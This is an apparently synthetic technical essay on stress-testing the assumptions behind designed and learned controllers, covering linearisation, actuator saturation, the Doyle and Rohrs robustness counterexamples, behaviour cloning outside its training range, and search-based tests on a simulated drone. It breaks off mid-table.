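# Stress-Testing the Operating Assumptions of Learned Controllers and AI Systems

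## What a controller's guarantee assumes

A controller is a rule that turns measurements into actions. Thermostats have one, as do drones that hold a set height. The neural network that moves a robot arm is also a controller, and so, on a broad reading, is a language model that works through a task by issuing commands and taking in the results. Control engineers, who have the longest experience with such rules, write a mathematical model of a machine, derive a controller from it, and prove that the two together will behave well. For example, they might prove that a drone will settle at its set height instead of swinging ever further from it. The proof assumes certain conditions, many of them adopted to make the mathematics tractable, and a machine in use can operate outside those conditions. Stress testing a controller's assumptions means searching for inputs that make this happen.

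A controller that is trained rather than designed may have no written list of such conditions, but it still depends on them. They are easier to recognise once the designed case is clear.

### The loop and its linear model

For the drone that has to hold its altitude, the reference is the altitude its operator wants. A sensor estimates the actual altitude, the controller compares it with the reference and computes a command, and the motors, which are the actuators, turn the command into thrust. The drone's body and the air around it make up the plant, the physical system the controller acts on. Thrust changes the altitude, which changes the next sensor reading and therefore the next command. Engineers call this circle a feedback loop, or closed loop. Mandrioli, Shin and colleagues (2023) use such a drone, with software that reads its sensors every millisecond, as the running example in *Stress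 Testing Control Loops in Cyber-Physical Systems*, where "cyber-physical" means that software and machinery are tightly coupled. They point out that testing the software by itself has limited value, because the requirements concern how the drone moves, which depends on both code and physics.

The equations of a real drone are nonlinear: doubling a cause does not double its effect. Few general methods exist for such equations, so engineers replace them with linear ones. They choose an operating point, the state in which they expect the system to spend most of its time, and approximate every curve by its tangent there:

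f(x) ≈ f(x₀) + f′(x₀)(x − x₀)

This method is called linearisation, and the drone's operating point is level flight. A drone tilted by an angle φ keeps only the fraction cos φ of its thrust for holding itself up. The tangent to cos φ at zero tilt is flat, so the fraction is always 1 in the linear model. At 10 degrees the error is 1.5%, which hardly matters, but at 45 degrees the drone has lost 29% of its lift and the model includes none of that loss. *ECE311-Dynamic Systems and Control* (2007), a University of Toronto course handout, explains that a linear model allows simple, systematic design methods but is valid only in a sufficiently small range around the chosen point. That range has to be calculated separately for each system.

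A linear model also fails when an actuator or sensor saturates. The textbook *Control Systems with Actuator Saturation* notes that every actuator and sensor has a maximum and a minimum. At these limits, it stops responding in proportion to its input. For example, a motor already at full power produces no more thrust when the controller commands more. Mandrioli and colleagues think saturation is the most common way for a linear model to fail in practice, because actuators are expensive and manufacturers buy the smallest that will do the job.

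A designed control law comes with a derivation, and a reader can check each step for the assumptions it relies on. A learned policy also maps measurements to actions, but it is produced by training on data, typically by adjusting the weights of a neural network until its outputs match recorded examples or earn a high score. The policy may well perform better than the designed law, but it has no derivation, which is the natural place to look for assumptions.

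### Six design assumptions

For designed controllers, Mandrioli and colleagues go through the stages of development and find six things that engineers take for granted:

1. The control loops do not disturb one another. Engineers design the altitude loop as if the drone never moved sideways, yet it tilts to move sideways and loses lift when it tilts.
2. Changes of mode do no harm. A drone may have one controller for fast flight and another for safe flight, each designed separately, and a switch between them in mid-air can make the motor commands jump.
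3. The physical model is accurate enough. How much thrust a propeller gives at a certain speed is hard to pin down; that the drone's frame will not bend is a safer bet.
4. The system stays near its operating point, so that the linear model remains valid. A saturated motor breaks this assumption.
5. The computer's numerical precision is adequate, although it stores only finitely many digits.
6. Running the controller in discrete time steps does not matter, although the equations describe continuous time.

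Their stress-testing method targets the fourth assumption. Software testers already have tools for precision and timing, and a test of the physical model has to be built anew for each application. It makes sense to test a controller alone before testing it with other loops and modes, because an altitude controller that performs badly alone is unlikely to do better when the horizontal controllers are driving the same motors. Some design methods relax some of the six assumptions. Robust control, for instance, allows for errors in the physical model. But these methods make assumptions of their own, and Mandrioli and colleagues conclude that how far a system can stray from its assumptions must ultimately be determined empirically.

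A system can still meet its requirements when an assumption is broken. The same authors simulate a simplified drone whose model is linear except that thrust is limited to the range from −2 to 2, and have it follow a reference altitude that jumps up and down. With slow jumps of size 0.6, the drone reaches each new altitude within seconds and the motors never saturate. With jumps of 1.5, the motors saturate for a while after each jump, but the drone still follows the reference. With faster jumps of 3.5, it no longer follows, and its altitude traces a triangular wave. The drone also fails to follow jumps of 0.6 when they come too quickly, although its motors stay within their limits. Linear theory predicts this failure, because every control loop has a limit on how fast it can respond. A search for broken assumptions (assumption falsification) would therefore find the jumps of 1.5 but miss the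 quick small ones, while a search for violated requirements (requirement falsification) would do the reverse.

Mandrioli and colleagues therefore define a system's design scope as the set of situations in which its design assumptions hold, or fail without affecting how it behaves. The run at 1.5 is inside the scope and the run at 3.5 is outside it. The scope has limits even if nobody has found them. A system's validated region is the set of conditions in which someone has proved or tested how it behaves. This concept applies equally well to a robot policy or a language-model agent, which may have no list of design assumptions from which to define a scope.

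### From the model to the machine

Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, a survey of how researchers state assumptions about cyber-physical systems, give the link between proof and machine a compact form. Let m be the model and d the material that went into the design, such as training data or calibration logs. Let w be the real system and e the environment in which it runs. Write Ĝ for the guarantee proved of the model, G for the corresponding guarantee about the real system, and A for the assumptions that connect the two. With ⊨ for "satisfies", and with d in place of their x because x will shortly stand for something else, their formula is

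(m, d ⊨ Ĝ) ∧ (w, e, m, d ⊨ A) ⇒ (w, e ⊨ G)

If the model has the property, and the assumptions hold between this model and this machine in this environment, then the machine has the property. A theorem or a verification program can settle the first condition without testing the machine, but the second depends on the actual machine and environment. Li and colleagues require that an assumption be falsifiable, meaning that evidence could show it to be wrong. Their example is the assumption of no distribution shift, which holds when the observations the system receives in operation follow the same statistical distribution as the data used to train and calibrate it. None of the six design assumptions covers distribution shift, although for a learned policy this assumption may matter most.

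In the formula, the assumption A is a sufficient condition for the guarantee G, although Li and colleagues describe an assumption as a necessary one. If A is false, G may be either true or false. The machine may still behave well, as the simulated drone did with saturated motors, but the formula no longer gives us a reason to expect it to.

### A worked example

One equation is enough to show all of this. Let x be the deviation of some quantity from its target, let x′ be its rate of change, and let the plant be

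x′ = x + u

where u is the controller's push and cannot leave the range from −1 to 1. Left alone, with u = 0, the deviation grows in proportion to itself, like the lean of a stick balanced on end, and doubles every 0.69 units of time. The engineer chooses the control law u = −2x, which pushes back twice as hard as the deviation grows.

Without the limit on u, substituting the law into the plant gives x′ = x − 2x = −x. The solution is x(t) = x₀e^(−t), so the deviation shrinks to zero from any starting value x₀. This result, Ĝ in the notation of Li and colleagues, is true of the model.

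Now restore the limit. The law demands more than 1 as soon as |x| exceeds 0.5, so up to 0.5 the linear analysis describes the real system exactly. Take a start above that, on the positive side (the negative side mirrors it). The actuator saturates at u = −1, and the equation becomes x′ = x − 1, with the solution

x(t) = 1 + (x₀ − 1)e^t

Between 0.5 and 1 the factor x₀ − 1 is negative, so x falls to 0.5 and then decays as in the linear analysis. The guarantee of return still holds even though the assumption has failed, but the return takes longer. Falling from 0.9 to 0.5 takes 1.61 time units, compared with 0.59 under the linear formula. Whether a start at 0.9 lies within the design scope depends on what the system is required to do. If it only has to return to zero, the scope includes every |x| below 1. If it has to come within 0.1 of zero in three time units, the scope ends at about |x|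 = 0.88. The definition of design scope refers to failures that do not affect behaviour, so applying it requires deciding which changes in behaviour count.

At x = 1 the full push cancels the growth and x stays constant. Beyond 1, x keeps growing even with the actuator at its limit. Starting from 1.1, it passes 3 after three time units. No other control law would help, because x′ = x + u is positive for every permitted u once x exceeds 1. Stein (2003), the printed version of a 1989 lecture to control engineers, lists among the basic facts about unstable plants that bounded control can stabilize them only locally, meaning that from some starting states even the strongest permitted push is too weak. The set of starting states from which the controlled system returns to its target is its region of attraction, which here is the interval between −1 and 1.

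The edge of that region can be abrupt. A system that starts at 0.99 comes within 0.1 of zero after 5.5 time units, but one that starts at 1.01 never does. Stein shows a similarly abrupt edge in a simulated controller for the X-29, a research aircraft that was violently unstable at subsonic speeds. Its control surfaces could move only so fast. The simulated aircraft responded to small commands as linear theory predicts. Somewhat larger commands brought the surfaces to their rate limit, and a very small further increase made the aircraft diverge.

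The region of attraction is seldom so easy to find for plants with more than one variable, even simple ones. In *Analytic Estimation of Region of Attraction of an LQR Controller*, Gross, Maywald and colleagues study one of the simplest nonlinear machines, a pendulum with limited torque. They control it with a linear-quadratic regulator, a standard law that balances deviation against effort in a linear model. Such a law usually works only locally on a nonlinear plant, and the known optimisation and sampling methods for estimating how far it works can be slow and hard to verify formally.

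### The same law, learned from data

Suppose the engineer uses supervised learning to train a neural network to reproduce the law's commands from recordings of the law in operation. This method is called behaviour cloning. The recordings cover deviations up to 0.6. The network copies the law perfectly in that range and outputs zero beyond it.

From a start at 0.7, the original law recovers. The copy applies no control, so the plant follows x′ = x, and x reaches 1 after 0.36 time units. Until then, a different controller could still have brought the plant back. The table gives how long the deviation takes to come within 0.1 of zero.

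| Start | Linear analysis | Law u = −2x with the limit | Learned copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1.39 | 1.39 | 1.39 |
| 0.55 | 1.70 | 1.71 | 1.71 |
| 0.7 | 1.95 | 2.12 | never |
| 0.9 | 2.20 | 3.22 | never |
| 1.1 | 2.40 | never | never |

The designed law fails where physical limits make failure unavoidable, but the copy fails at 0.6 because the recordings stopped there. When the designed law gets into difficulty, its actuator is saturated, so a saturation test will detect the problem. The same test would miss the copy's failure, because the copy loses control of the plant while its actuator is idle. The violated condition was that x should resemble the training data, and monitoring the actuator doesn't show whether that condition holds.

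The example's network outputs zero outside its data, and Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) report similar behaviour in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*. Across eight image and text datasets, the networks' outputs drifted towards a constant as inputs grew less like the training data. This constant was often near the best single answer one could give without looking at the input, which for a network trained on squared error is the average of the training targets. In the example, the average command is zero because the recordings are spread evenly on both sides of zero. However, the finding concerns inputs with very many dimensions, and it has exceptions, including adversarially chosen inputs.

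Small networks with one input may well do something else. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (2020) shows that plain feedforward networks built from ReLU units, which pass positive values unchanged and block negative ones, quickly become linear outside the range of their data. A ReLU network that had learned −2x from the recorded demands might continue that line and so recover from 0.9, essentially by luck. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) reports a measurement in which a network of GELU units diverged on both sides, although a single GELU unit, a smooth relative of ReLU, grows linearly on one side and goes flat on the other. The behavior of a single unit is therefore not a safe guide to the behavior of the network. Two copies with the same score on the recordings can thus have different regions of attraction.

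The example also assumes that the copy is perfect where it has data. Real copies make small errors, and an unstable plant can amplify them. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, prove that when the learner does not know the plant and the plant may be unstable, any method that learns only from an expert's recorded trajectories will, in the worst case, make errors that grow exponentially with the length of the task. *Online Imitation Learning for Stabilizing Vlasov–Poisson Plasmas* (2026) constructs such a case for a plasma, a gas of charged particles. The plasma has two unstable patterns of motion, and the demonstrations show only one of them. A clone can match the demonstrations arbitrarily closely and still have a slight bias in the unobserved pattern, and that bias grows exponentially once the clone controls the plasma.

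Both results depend on which states the data contain. A good expert keeps the system near its target, so its recordings contain little information about recovery from far away. Simchowitz and colleagues also show that if the expert's trajectories are spread widely enough, plain behaviour cloning avoids the exponential growth, even on a plant that is unstable without control. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) studies a similar remedy that adds deliberate exploration to the demonstrations. For the one-dimensional plant, starting some of the recordings at 0.9 would be enough.

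### What an audit would have to establish

An auditor who receives the learned copy, which scored perfectly on the recordings, needs a requirement precise enough that a test could show the copy violates it. Even under the designed law, the starting states from which the system eventually returns to zero differ from those from which it returns within three time units. A claim that the policy is stable cannot be checked unless it specifies the set of starting states it covers. Li and colleagues ask researchers to report the shape and size of that set, and how sensitive the guarantee is to its size.

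To tell whether a failure was avoidable, the auditor also needs to know the limit that physics sets. In the example the limit is 1, but only if the model is right. If the deviation actually grows at 1.25 times its own size, the limit drops to 0.8. It also drops to 0.8 if a worn motor delivers four fifths of its rated push, or if a steady wind pushes away from the target with a strength of 0.2. Someone has to measure the machine to find out which of these is the case, because it can't be determined from a proof about the model.

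Tests will reveal the policy's own limit only if they go beyond its data. If a thousand starting states were drawn uniformly between −0.6 and 0.6, all would succeed, and testing a million would reveal nothing more. If they were drawn between −1 and 1, about 400 in every thousand would fail. It is not always easy to tell from a published evaluation which kind of test was run. *Topological Feasibility Guarantees for Differentiable Predictive Control* (2026) tests neural policies on an unstable linear plant with a bounded input, using 1,000 random starts and simulating each for 50 seconds. This tests the region the starts were drawn from thoroughly but provides no evidence about starts outside it.

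The guarantee can also depend on sensor accuracy. If the sensor reads 0.1 too high, the copy receives 0.65 when the true deviation is 0.55, outputs zero, and fails to stabilize a plant that it would otherwise have stabilized. The designed law with the same faulty sensor settles slightly off target. Li and colleagues recommend stating bounds on sensor noise and, for neural components, the limits of their intended operating domain. These statements are still needed when something has been proved about the network. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) observes that such results hold for a specified set of inputs and a specified model, and engineers must still relate those inputs and that model to the system as a whole.

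For unstable plants, Stein advised limiting what operators can command and verifying that the worst outside disturbance cannot push the system out of its region of attraction. For the learned copy, this means either showing that no gust, command or sensor fault expected in use will take x past 0.6, or collecting demonstrations with x closer to 1 and retraining.

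## Theoretical results on broken assumptions

Limits on commands and disturbances protect a control loop from large deviations, but the loop can still fail near its operating point if the plant there differs enough from the model. Dahleh, Dahleh and Verghese note in *Robust Stability in SISO Systems* that models of plants are almost never perfect. Control theorists can calculate how much model error a given loop tolerates, but the calculation also depends on assumptions, and two counterexamples from around 1980 changed what engineers were willing to conclude from a proof.

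### How much error a loop tolerates

If a motor delivers k times the commanded push in the earlier one-variable plant x′ = x + u with the law u = −2x, then x′ = (1 − 2k)x, and the deviation shrinks as long as k is above 0.5. In this model, the loop remains stable if its gain falls by less than half or rises by any amount. This range is its gain margin.

The phase margin measures how much extra delay the loop can tolerate before it stops being stable. If an engineer cuts the loop and feeds in a sinusoid at the cut, the sinusoid comes back with its size changed and a shift in time. In the example, it comes back at its original size when its frequency is √3, about 1.73 radians per unit of time. The phase margin is the extra shift at that frequency that would make the closed loop sustain the sinusoid instead of damping it. Here it is 60°, a sixth of a cycle, which amounts to a delay of 0.60 time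 units. If sensing and computing together take longer than that, the loop is unstable.

Each of these margins covers a single kind of error. The small-gain condition covers errors of any shape, provided that they are small enough. Write the real plant as the model multiplied by (1 + Δ), where the relative error Δ may differ from one frequency ω to another. Let T be the closed-loop response, meaning how strongly the output follows a sinusoidal reference. The effect of an error travels round the loop and returns multiplied by ΔT, so it dies out if

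|Δ(ω)| · |T(ω)| < 1 at every frequency ω

With a reference r, the example's law becomes u = 2(r − x), the loop becomes x′ = −x + 2r, and |T| is 2/√(1 + ω²). This magnitude peaks at 2 when the reference is constant, so the loop stays stable under any relative error that is below 0.5 at every frequency. LibreTexts' *Stability Robustness Analysis* gives the condition in a weighted form that lets the permitted error vary with frequency. In the example, |T| is only 0.2 at ω = 10, so the relative error there can be almost 5 without destabilizing the loop.

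The condition is both necessary and sufficient for the loop to be stable under every error below a given size. The proof in NASA's *Robust Stability With Unstructured Uncertainty* (2025), a workshop lecture, constructs an error that destabilises the loop when the condition fails, and engineers can then try that error in a nonlinear simulation. In the example, one such error is Δ = −0.5, which halves the motor's push. The equation becomes x′ = 0, and the deviation never shrinks. However, the condition can be far too strict for a particular error. A motor four times as strong as modelled has Δ = 3 and breaks the condition, yet the loop remains stable. LibreTexts notes that the theorem does not use any structure the error may have, such as being a pure change of gain.

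In this example, the gain margin also predicts where saturation makes the controller fail. At a deviation x above 0.5, the saturated actuator delivers a fraction 1/(2x) of the commanded input. That fraction falls to one half, the limit of the gain margin, at x = 1, which is also where the region of attraction ends. In systems with more variables, the two limits seldom match this closely.

All of these numbers depend on a description of the error that somebody has to supply, typically a bound on Δ at each frequency and the assumption that the error is linear and does not change over time. "Robust control: Fooled by assumptions" (Safonov, 2016) identifies the mismatch between such prior descriptions and reality as a problem for both robust control and model-based adaptive control. A margin of 0.5 is therefore conditional on the description, and it does not measure whether the real error is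 0.1 or 0.7.

### An optimal design with no guaranteed margin

By the mid-1970s the most admired design method, linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) control, combined two optimal parts. The first, the linear-quadratic regulator, needs the value of every variable in the plant's state. The second, the Kalman filter, estimates the variables that no sensor measures. It runs a model of the plant in parallel with the plant and corrects the model's state whenever the predicted measurement differs from the real one. If the model is right, engineers can design the two parts separately and the combination is still optimal.

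Safonov and Fan (1997), in *Special Issue on Multivariable Stability Margin*, recall that early applications disappointed the theorists. In a classified study, an LQG controller made a simulated Trident submarine surface unexpectedly in moderately rough seas. A study for the F-8C Crusader aircraft concluded that designs from pure theory needed common-sense changes. According to Safonov and Fan, the cause was too little attention to stability margins, a classical idea that most doctoral students in control no longer studied.

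In 1975 P. K. Wong, a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), proved that a linear-quadratic regulator with the full state available tolerates a 50% loss of gain, or any increase, in all its control channels at once. A year later Safonov and Michael Athans extended the result to phase shifts of up to 60°. The controller u = −2x has exactly these margins. It is the linear-quadratic regulator for its plant when the designer penalises only effort. It remained an open question whether any such guarantee still held when a Kalman filter was added.

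John Doyle settled the question in 1978 with a plant of two variables:

x₁′ = x₁ + x₂ + w
x₂′ = x₂ + u + w

Here w is a random push, and the only sensor measures x₁, with some noise. The designer chooses a number q, which says how heavily deviation counts against effort, and a number σ, the assumed strength of the push. The optimal regulator then has gain F = 2 + √(4 + q) and the optimal filter has gain H = 2 + √(4 + σ). Now let the real actuator deliver g times the commanded push, while the filter's model still has g = 1. The loop is unstable as soon as

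g > 1 + 1/(FH)

When q and σ both equal 1, an actuator 5.6% stronger than modelled is enough to destabilize the closed loop. When both equal 100, 0.7% is enough, and larger values bring this threshold arbitrarily close to zero, so no stability margin holds for every LQG design.

The example works because the filter assumes that g is 1. Each command moves the plant by gu and the filter's model by u. When g is 1, the estimation error evolves independently of the commands, so the regulator and filter can be designed separately. Otherwise, every command adds to the estimation error, which then affects the next command. Both gains multiply the mismatch, which is why the product FH appears. Raising q makes the regulator more aggressive, and raising σ makes the filter correct itself faster. Engineers had often treated both as practical ways to make a design less sensitive, but in this plant they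 make it more sensitive.

Stable plants with margins just as small are easy to construct, so the problem is not limited to unstable ones. Doyle advised testing the margins of each design individually. As a possible repair, he suggested designing the filter for fictitious extra noise, which trades some estimation accuracy for tolerance. In 1979 he published another example, which showed the pitfalls of checking margins one loop at a time, as engineers then did. A system can pass every such check and still be fragile when two gains change together. The checks relied on the assumption that loops do not disturb one another, the first of the six that Mandrioli and colleagues list.

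### Adaptive controllers and neglected dynamics

One way to handle a plant model that may be wrong is to use an adaptive controller, which changes its own gains during operation based on the difference between the plant's output and a reference model's output. Aircraft designers adopted the idea early, and the X-15 research aircraft lost in 1967 carried such a controller. Around 1980, several groups proved adaptive schemes stable, assuming that the engineer knew the plant's relative degree, which is roughly the number of integrations between command and output.

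Charles Rohrs, then a doctoral student at MIT, and three co-authors challenged that assumption in Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1982), *Robustness of Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*. Other researchers found errors in the simulations, and the corrected version appeared as Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1985), *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*. Its nominal plant is about as simple as a plant can be. In the notation of transfer functions, where s stands for taking the rate of change, it is 2/(s + 1), which means y′ = −y + 2u. The real plant has one more factor:

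2/(s + 1) · 229/(s² + 30s + 229)

The added factor describes motions that die out fifteen times as quickly as the plant's own. It has little effect on slow signals. At one radian per second, it changes the amplitude of a sinusoid by 0.4% and delays it by 7.5°.

The control law is u = k·r − K·y, with r the reference and y the measured output. The reference model is 3/(s + 3), which the nominal plant matches exactly when K = 1 and k = 1.5. With e for the output minus the reference model's output, the gains change according to

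K′ = e·y and k′ = −e·r

These rules provably bring e to zero for the nominal plant. The simulations start at K = 0.65 and k = 1.14. With those gains fixed, the controller's closed-loop response peaks at 0.57, so it tolerates relative errors up to 1.77. The neglected factor causes a relative error of at most 1.16, so any failure in the simulations is due to the adaptation.

Rohrs and colleagues applied the reference r = 0.3 + 1.85 sin 16.1t. The instability develops as follows.

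1. The plant cannot match the reference model at 16.1 radians per second, so e contains a sinusoid of that frequency, as do y and r.
2. The adaptation rule multiplies two sinusoids of the same frequency. Their product has a constant part, and the rule integrates it, so the gains drift steadily.
3. The drifting gains multiply r and y again. The command therefore contains a sinusoid at 16.1 whose size grows with time.
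4. On the nominal plant the response would lag by less than 90° and would work against the error. With the neglected factor it lags by 180° at this frequency, so it adds to the error. Once the gain around this loop exceeds 1, every signal grows without limit.

This happened while the gains were still well inside the range in which the linearised system is stable. With a sinusoid of 8 radians per second, where the lag is 133°, the simulation remained stable.

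An engineer can restrict the reference signals but not the disturbances. In another run, Rohrs and colleagues set r to zero and added a constant disturbance of 3 to the measured output. This makes e and y the same signal, so the rule becomes K′ = e² and K can only rise. The measured output settles near 3/(1 + 2K), which looks harmless because it shrinks as K grows. But with the neglected factor included, the loop is stable only for K below 17.0, and solving for the drift shows that K crosses this limit at about 800 seconds. A smaller disturbance only delays this, since the time to instability is inversely proportional to the square of the disturbance. Sinusoidal disturbances had the same effect at every frequency they tried.

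Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1983) concluded in a report version of their paper that existing adaptive algorithms were not serious practical alternatives to other methods. The journal version is milder and allows their use where engineers can guarantee stability by other means, such as switching to a backup controller known to be stable.

### Repairs and what they cost

A timeline by the IEEE Control Systems Society (2021) lists the modifications that followed Rohrs's example. A dead zone stops adaptation while the error is below a threshold. Leakage adds a term that steadily pulls the gains back towards a default. Projection keeps them within a set chosen in advance. The table shows where K would end up under each modification in the constant-disturbance run, calculated as if the loop stays settled while K drifts. The loop is stable only if K is below 17.0.

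| Repair | Disturbance of 3 | Disturbance of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| None | passes 17.0 after about 800 s | passes 17.0 after about 18 s |
| Dead zone, \|e\| below 0.5 | 2.5 | passes 17.0 |
| Leakage, K′ = e² − 0.01K | 5.75 | passes 17.0 |
| Projection, K at most 10 | 10 | 10 |

The dead zone and the leak both work for the disturbance they were sized for and fail for a much larger one. Even when they work, the dead zone leaves a permanent error of up to 0.5, and the leak pulls the gains away from their ideal values when there is no disturbance. Projection works in both columns, but only because 10 is below 17, and checking that requires information about the dynamics that the model left out.

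Karl Johan Åström, in a commentary printed with the paper by Rohrs and colleagues, instead attributed the trouble to the constant reference, which carries enough information to determine only one parameter while the controller adjusts two. On the nominal plant, every pair with k − K = 0.5 tracks a constant reference perfectly, including K = 20 and k = 20.5, which would make the real plant unstable. Disturbances make the gains drift along this line. A sinusoidal reference determines both gains, an instance of what control theorists call persistent excitation, and it stops the drift if its frequency is low enough and its amplitude large enough. For references that lack such content, Åström proposed adding a probing signal or switching the adaptation off, following the rule "don't fit a model to bad data".

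Probing also has the drawback of moving the plant when nobody wants it to move. Rohrs and colleagues add that the tolerance gained may be extremely small, and that high-frequency excitation itself destabilises the loop. They seem to have the stronger argument here, although Åström's diagnosis explains why a constant reference is so dangerous.

According to *Robust adaptive control in the presence of unmodeled dynamics*, an MIT thesis, finding practically meaningful margins remained an open problem long after the foundations were laid in the early 1980s. The thesis offers a solution for a class of linear plants whose states can all be measured. In *Trustable Autonomous Systems Using Adaptive Control*, Matsutani, Annaswamy and colleagues obtain such margins for these plants using a smooth form of projection. The restored guarantee depends on a new set of conditions.

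### Testing models and controllers against data

Every result so far starts from a set of possible plants, which may not include the real one. *Model Validation* (Smith and Doyle, 1992) gives a calculation for testing such a set against experimental data. The engineer specifies a nominal model and bounds on the model error and noise, then records an experiment. The calculation determines whether any error and noise signal within those bounds would make the model reproduce the record exactly. If not, the data rule out the whole set. Otherwise, the set is consistent with this experiment, but another might still rule it out. Smith and Doyle therefore call the term "model validation" misleading, since experiments can only invalidate a model.

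In the one-variable plant, whether the data refute the set in time depends on what the set contains. Suppose the engineer does not know about saturation and assumes that the actuator delivers between 0.5 and 1.5 times the commanded push, in a ratio that may vary from moment to moment. Measurements of x′ are accurate to 0.05. At x = 0.9 the law commands a push of 1.8 and the plant receives 1, a ratio of 0.56, which the set allows. At x = 1.1 the ratio is 0.45, and even the most favourable measurement error cannot bring the ratio up to 0.5, so the data refute the set, but the plant can no longer recover from that deviation.

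If the engineer had made the stronger assumption that the ratio was constant, two records, one at 0.4 (where the ratio is 1) and one at 0.9, would have disproved it while the plant was still safe. Wide error sets are harder to refute, so any warning may come too late to be useful.

The original test needs frequency-domain measurements and treats noise as a signal of bounded energy, which Smith and Doyle admit is very restrictive for the design of experiments. *A time-domain approach to model validation* (Poolla, Khargonekar and colleagues, 1994) gives computationally tractable algorithms that work directly with inputs and outputs recorded over time. An engineer can still attribute a mismatch between the model and the data wholly to noise or wholly to model error, and only further experiments help to separate the two. Smith and Doyle also suggest using the test during operation, since the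 machine may be wearing out if the smallest error needed to explain the data keeps growing.

In 1997 Safonov and Tung-Ching Tsao applied the same logic to controllers, without a model of the plant. Their method, unfalsified control, uses recorded commands and measurements to compute, for each candidate controller, the reference that would have led it to issue those commands. It then checks whether the recorded output would have met the requirement for that reference.

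Suppose the plant has been held at x = 0.4 by a steady command of −0.4, and the output must settle within 0.1 of the reference. The candidate u = 2(r − x) would have issued that command for r = 0.2. The output is 0.2 away from that reference, so the record rules this candidate out, even though it never controlled the plant. The candidate u = 10(r − x) would have issued the same command for r = 0.36, which is only 0.04 from the output, so it is not ruled out. However, it tolerates a delay of only 0.15 time units, compared with 0.60 for the rejected candidate, and a steady record cannot reveal this. Used in real time, the method switches among the controllers that the data have not yet ruled out.

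### What carries over to learned policies

Near the target, the behaviour-cloned network of the earlier example has the same margins as the law it copied. It tolerates a halving of the gain, a phase shift of up to 60°, and relative errors below 0.5. An auditor could correctly compute these margins from the network's slope at zero, but could not detect from them the fault at 0.6, where the output drops to zero. To assess larger deviations, the auditor would need a bound on the difference between the network and the law over a whole region. Proofs about networks, such as Lyapunov certificates, are meant to establish statements of this kind.

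Margins can also be measured without access to the weights. A tester scales or delays every command, increasing the change until the policy fails in simulation. Suppose the copy starts at a deviation of 0.55, with a delay of 0.3 time units and no command until the first reading arrives. By then the deviation has grown to 0.74. The network gives one brief push, but the delayed readings after that are all above 0.6, so it outputs zero and the plant does not recover. The designed law recovers from the same start with the same delay. The test therefore finds the fault at half the delay that the calculated margin permits. The measured margin applies only to the starting states and inputs tried, with no guarantee for others.

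Rohrs's example applies only by analogy to policies that keep learning in use, because its mathematics concerns particular update rules on linear plants. During the slow drift in that example, the output looked settled and the change was visible only in the gains. Someone who audits a policy with changing weights should likewise record the weights, or at least repeat the margin tests as the weights change.

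For policies that read camera images and for language-model agents, the difficulty is defining a numerical margin in the first place. "A relative error below 0.5 at every frequency" has a meaning because control engineers agreed on a model, a way to measure distance from it, and a set of errors to guard against. Most learned systems have none of these, so a numerical margin for them would have no clear meaning. Refuting a claim about such a system requires only that the claim be definite. For example, one recorded deletion without a question refutes the claim that an agent always asks before it deletes a file, but ten thousand runs without such a deletion do not prove it.

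## Search experiments on conventional controllers

A conventionally designed control loop is expected to behave like its linear model within its design scope, and this claim is specific enough to refute. Mandrioli and colleagues test it by connecting the control software to a simulated plant, giving it increasingly large and fast reference signals, and searching for the point at which the output no longer resembles that of a linear system. Engineers can rely on their proofs up to that point but have to test the loop beyond it. Most other search methods look for violated requirements, so they need a requirement that applies to every input they try.

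### Tests as points on a map

Each test is a reference signal of the form

r(t) = αφ(γt)

Here φ is a shape, such as a square wave, that repeats once per unit of time and spans one unit from its lowest value to its highest. The number α sets the size of the signal, and γ sets its speed. If φ is a square wave, α = 1.5 and γ = 0.1, the drone has to jump between two heights 1.5 metres apart, completing a full cycle every ten seconds.

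Any such signal is a sum of sinusoids. A square wave, for example, contains one at its own frequency and weaker ones at odd multiples of that frequency. Raising α enlarges all the sinusoids by the same factor, and raising γ moves them all to higher frequencies, but neither changes the pattern they form. A tester can therefore adjust α and γ to move a test freely around a plot of amplitude against frequency, where the strongest sinusoid marks the test's position.

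The linear model holds near the bottom of the map, where inputs are small. The loop's bandwidth divides this zone into slow references, which the plant tracks, and fast ones, which it largely filters out. Higher up, the motors start to saturate or other non-linear effects appear, but the plant still behaves as it should. In the top zone, these effects change the behaviour, and linear theory no longer predicts it. The design scope is everything below the top zone. Its upper boundary slopes down to the right because a quick change takes more thrust than a slow one of the same size.

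The map is a sketch, and Mandrioli and colleagues point out that nobody knows its boundaries before testing. They found a similar map in only one control textbook, from 1959. A single sinusoid doesn't determine which zone a test belongs to. Two of the drone flights described below share almost the same component, at 1 hertz with an amplitude of 0.2, but the rest of their signals differ, so one flight is linear and the other is not.

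### Two scores and three expectations

When a linear system receives a sinusoid, its output settles into a sinusoid of the same frequency, with a different size and timing. Saturation and other non-linear effects can add frequencies that the input did not contain. The degree of non-linearity measures these additions:

degree of non-linearity = (largest output component at a new frequency) / (largest input component)

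A frequency counts as new if the input has no main component at that frequency. A main component is one that exceeds a set fraction of the largest component. In the drone example, the fraction is a tenth.

The software finds the components with a discrete Fourier transform, which measures a signal only at evenly spaced frequencies. If the test runs through its shape once, those frequencies are all multiples of the shape's frequency, where the input may already have components. Running through the shape ten times adds nine measured frequencies between each neighbouring pair. φ therefore has to be periodic, and the repetitions make the tests longer.

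The degree of filtering is calculated separately for each frequency f in the input:

degree of filtering = 1 − |output at f| / |input at f|

The degree of filtering is 0 when the plant tracks that component perfectly, 1 when the component disappears, and negative when the plant amplifies it. The bandwidth is the frequency at which the degree of filtering passes 0.5.

From the map, Mandrioli and colleagues derive three expectations:

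1. A larger or faster input of the same shape gives a higher degree of non-linearity.
2. Among tests that behave linearly, a faster input of the same shape gives more filtering.
3. The bandwidth is the same whatever the shape of the input.

Each is a metamorphic relation, a rule about how the output should change when the input changes in a known way. Testers use such rules when they cannot determine the correct output for a single input.

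### Four flights

The simplified drone of the earlier example shows how the score works. The input in each case is a square wave, repeated ten times.

| Jump | Period | Motors saturate | Drone follows | Degree of non-linearity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
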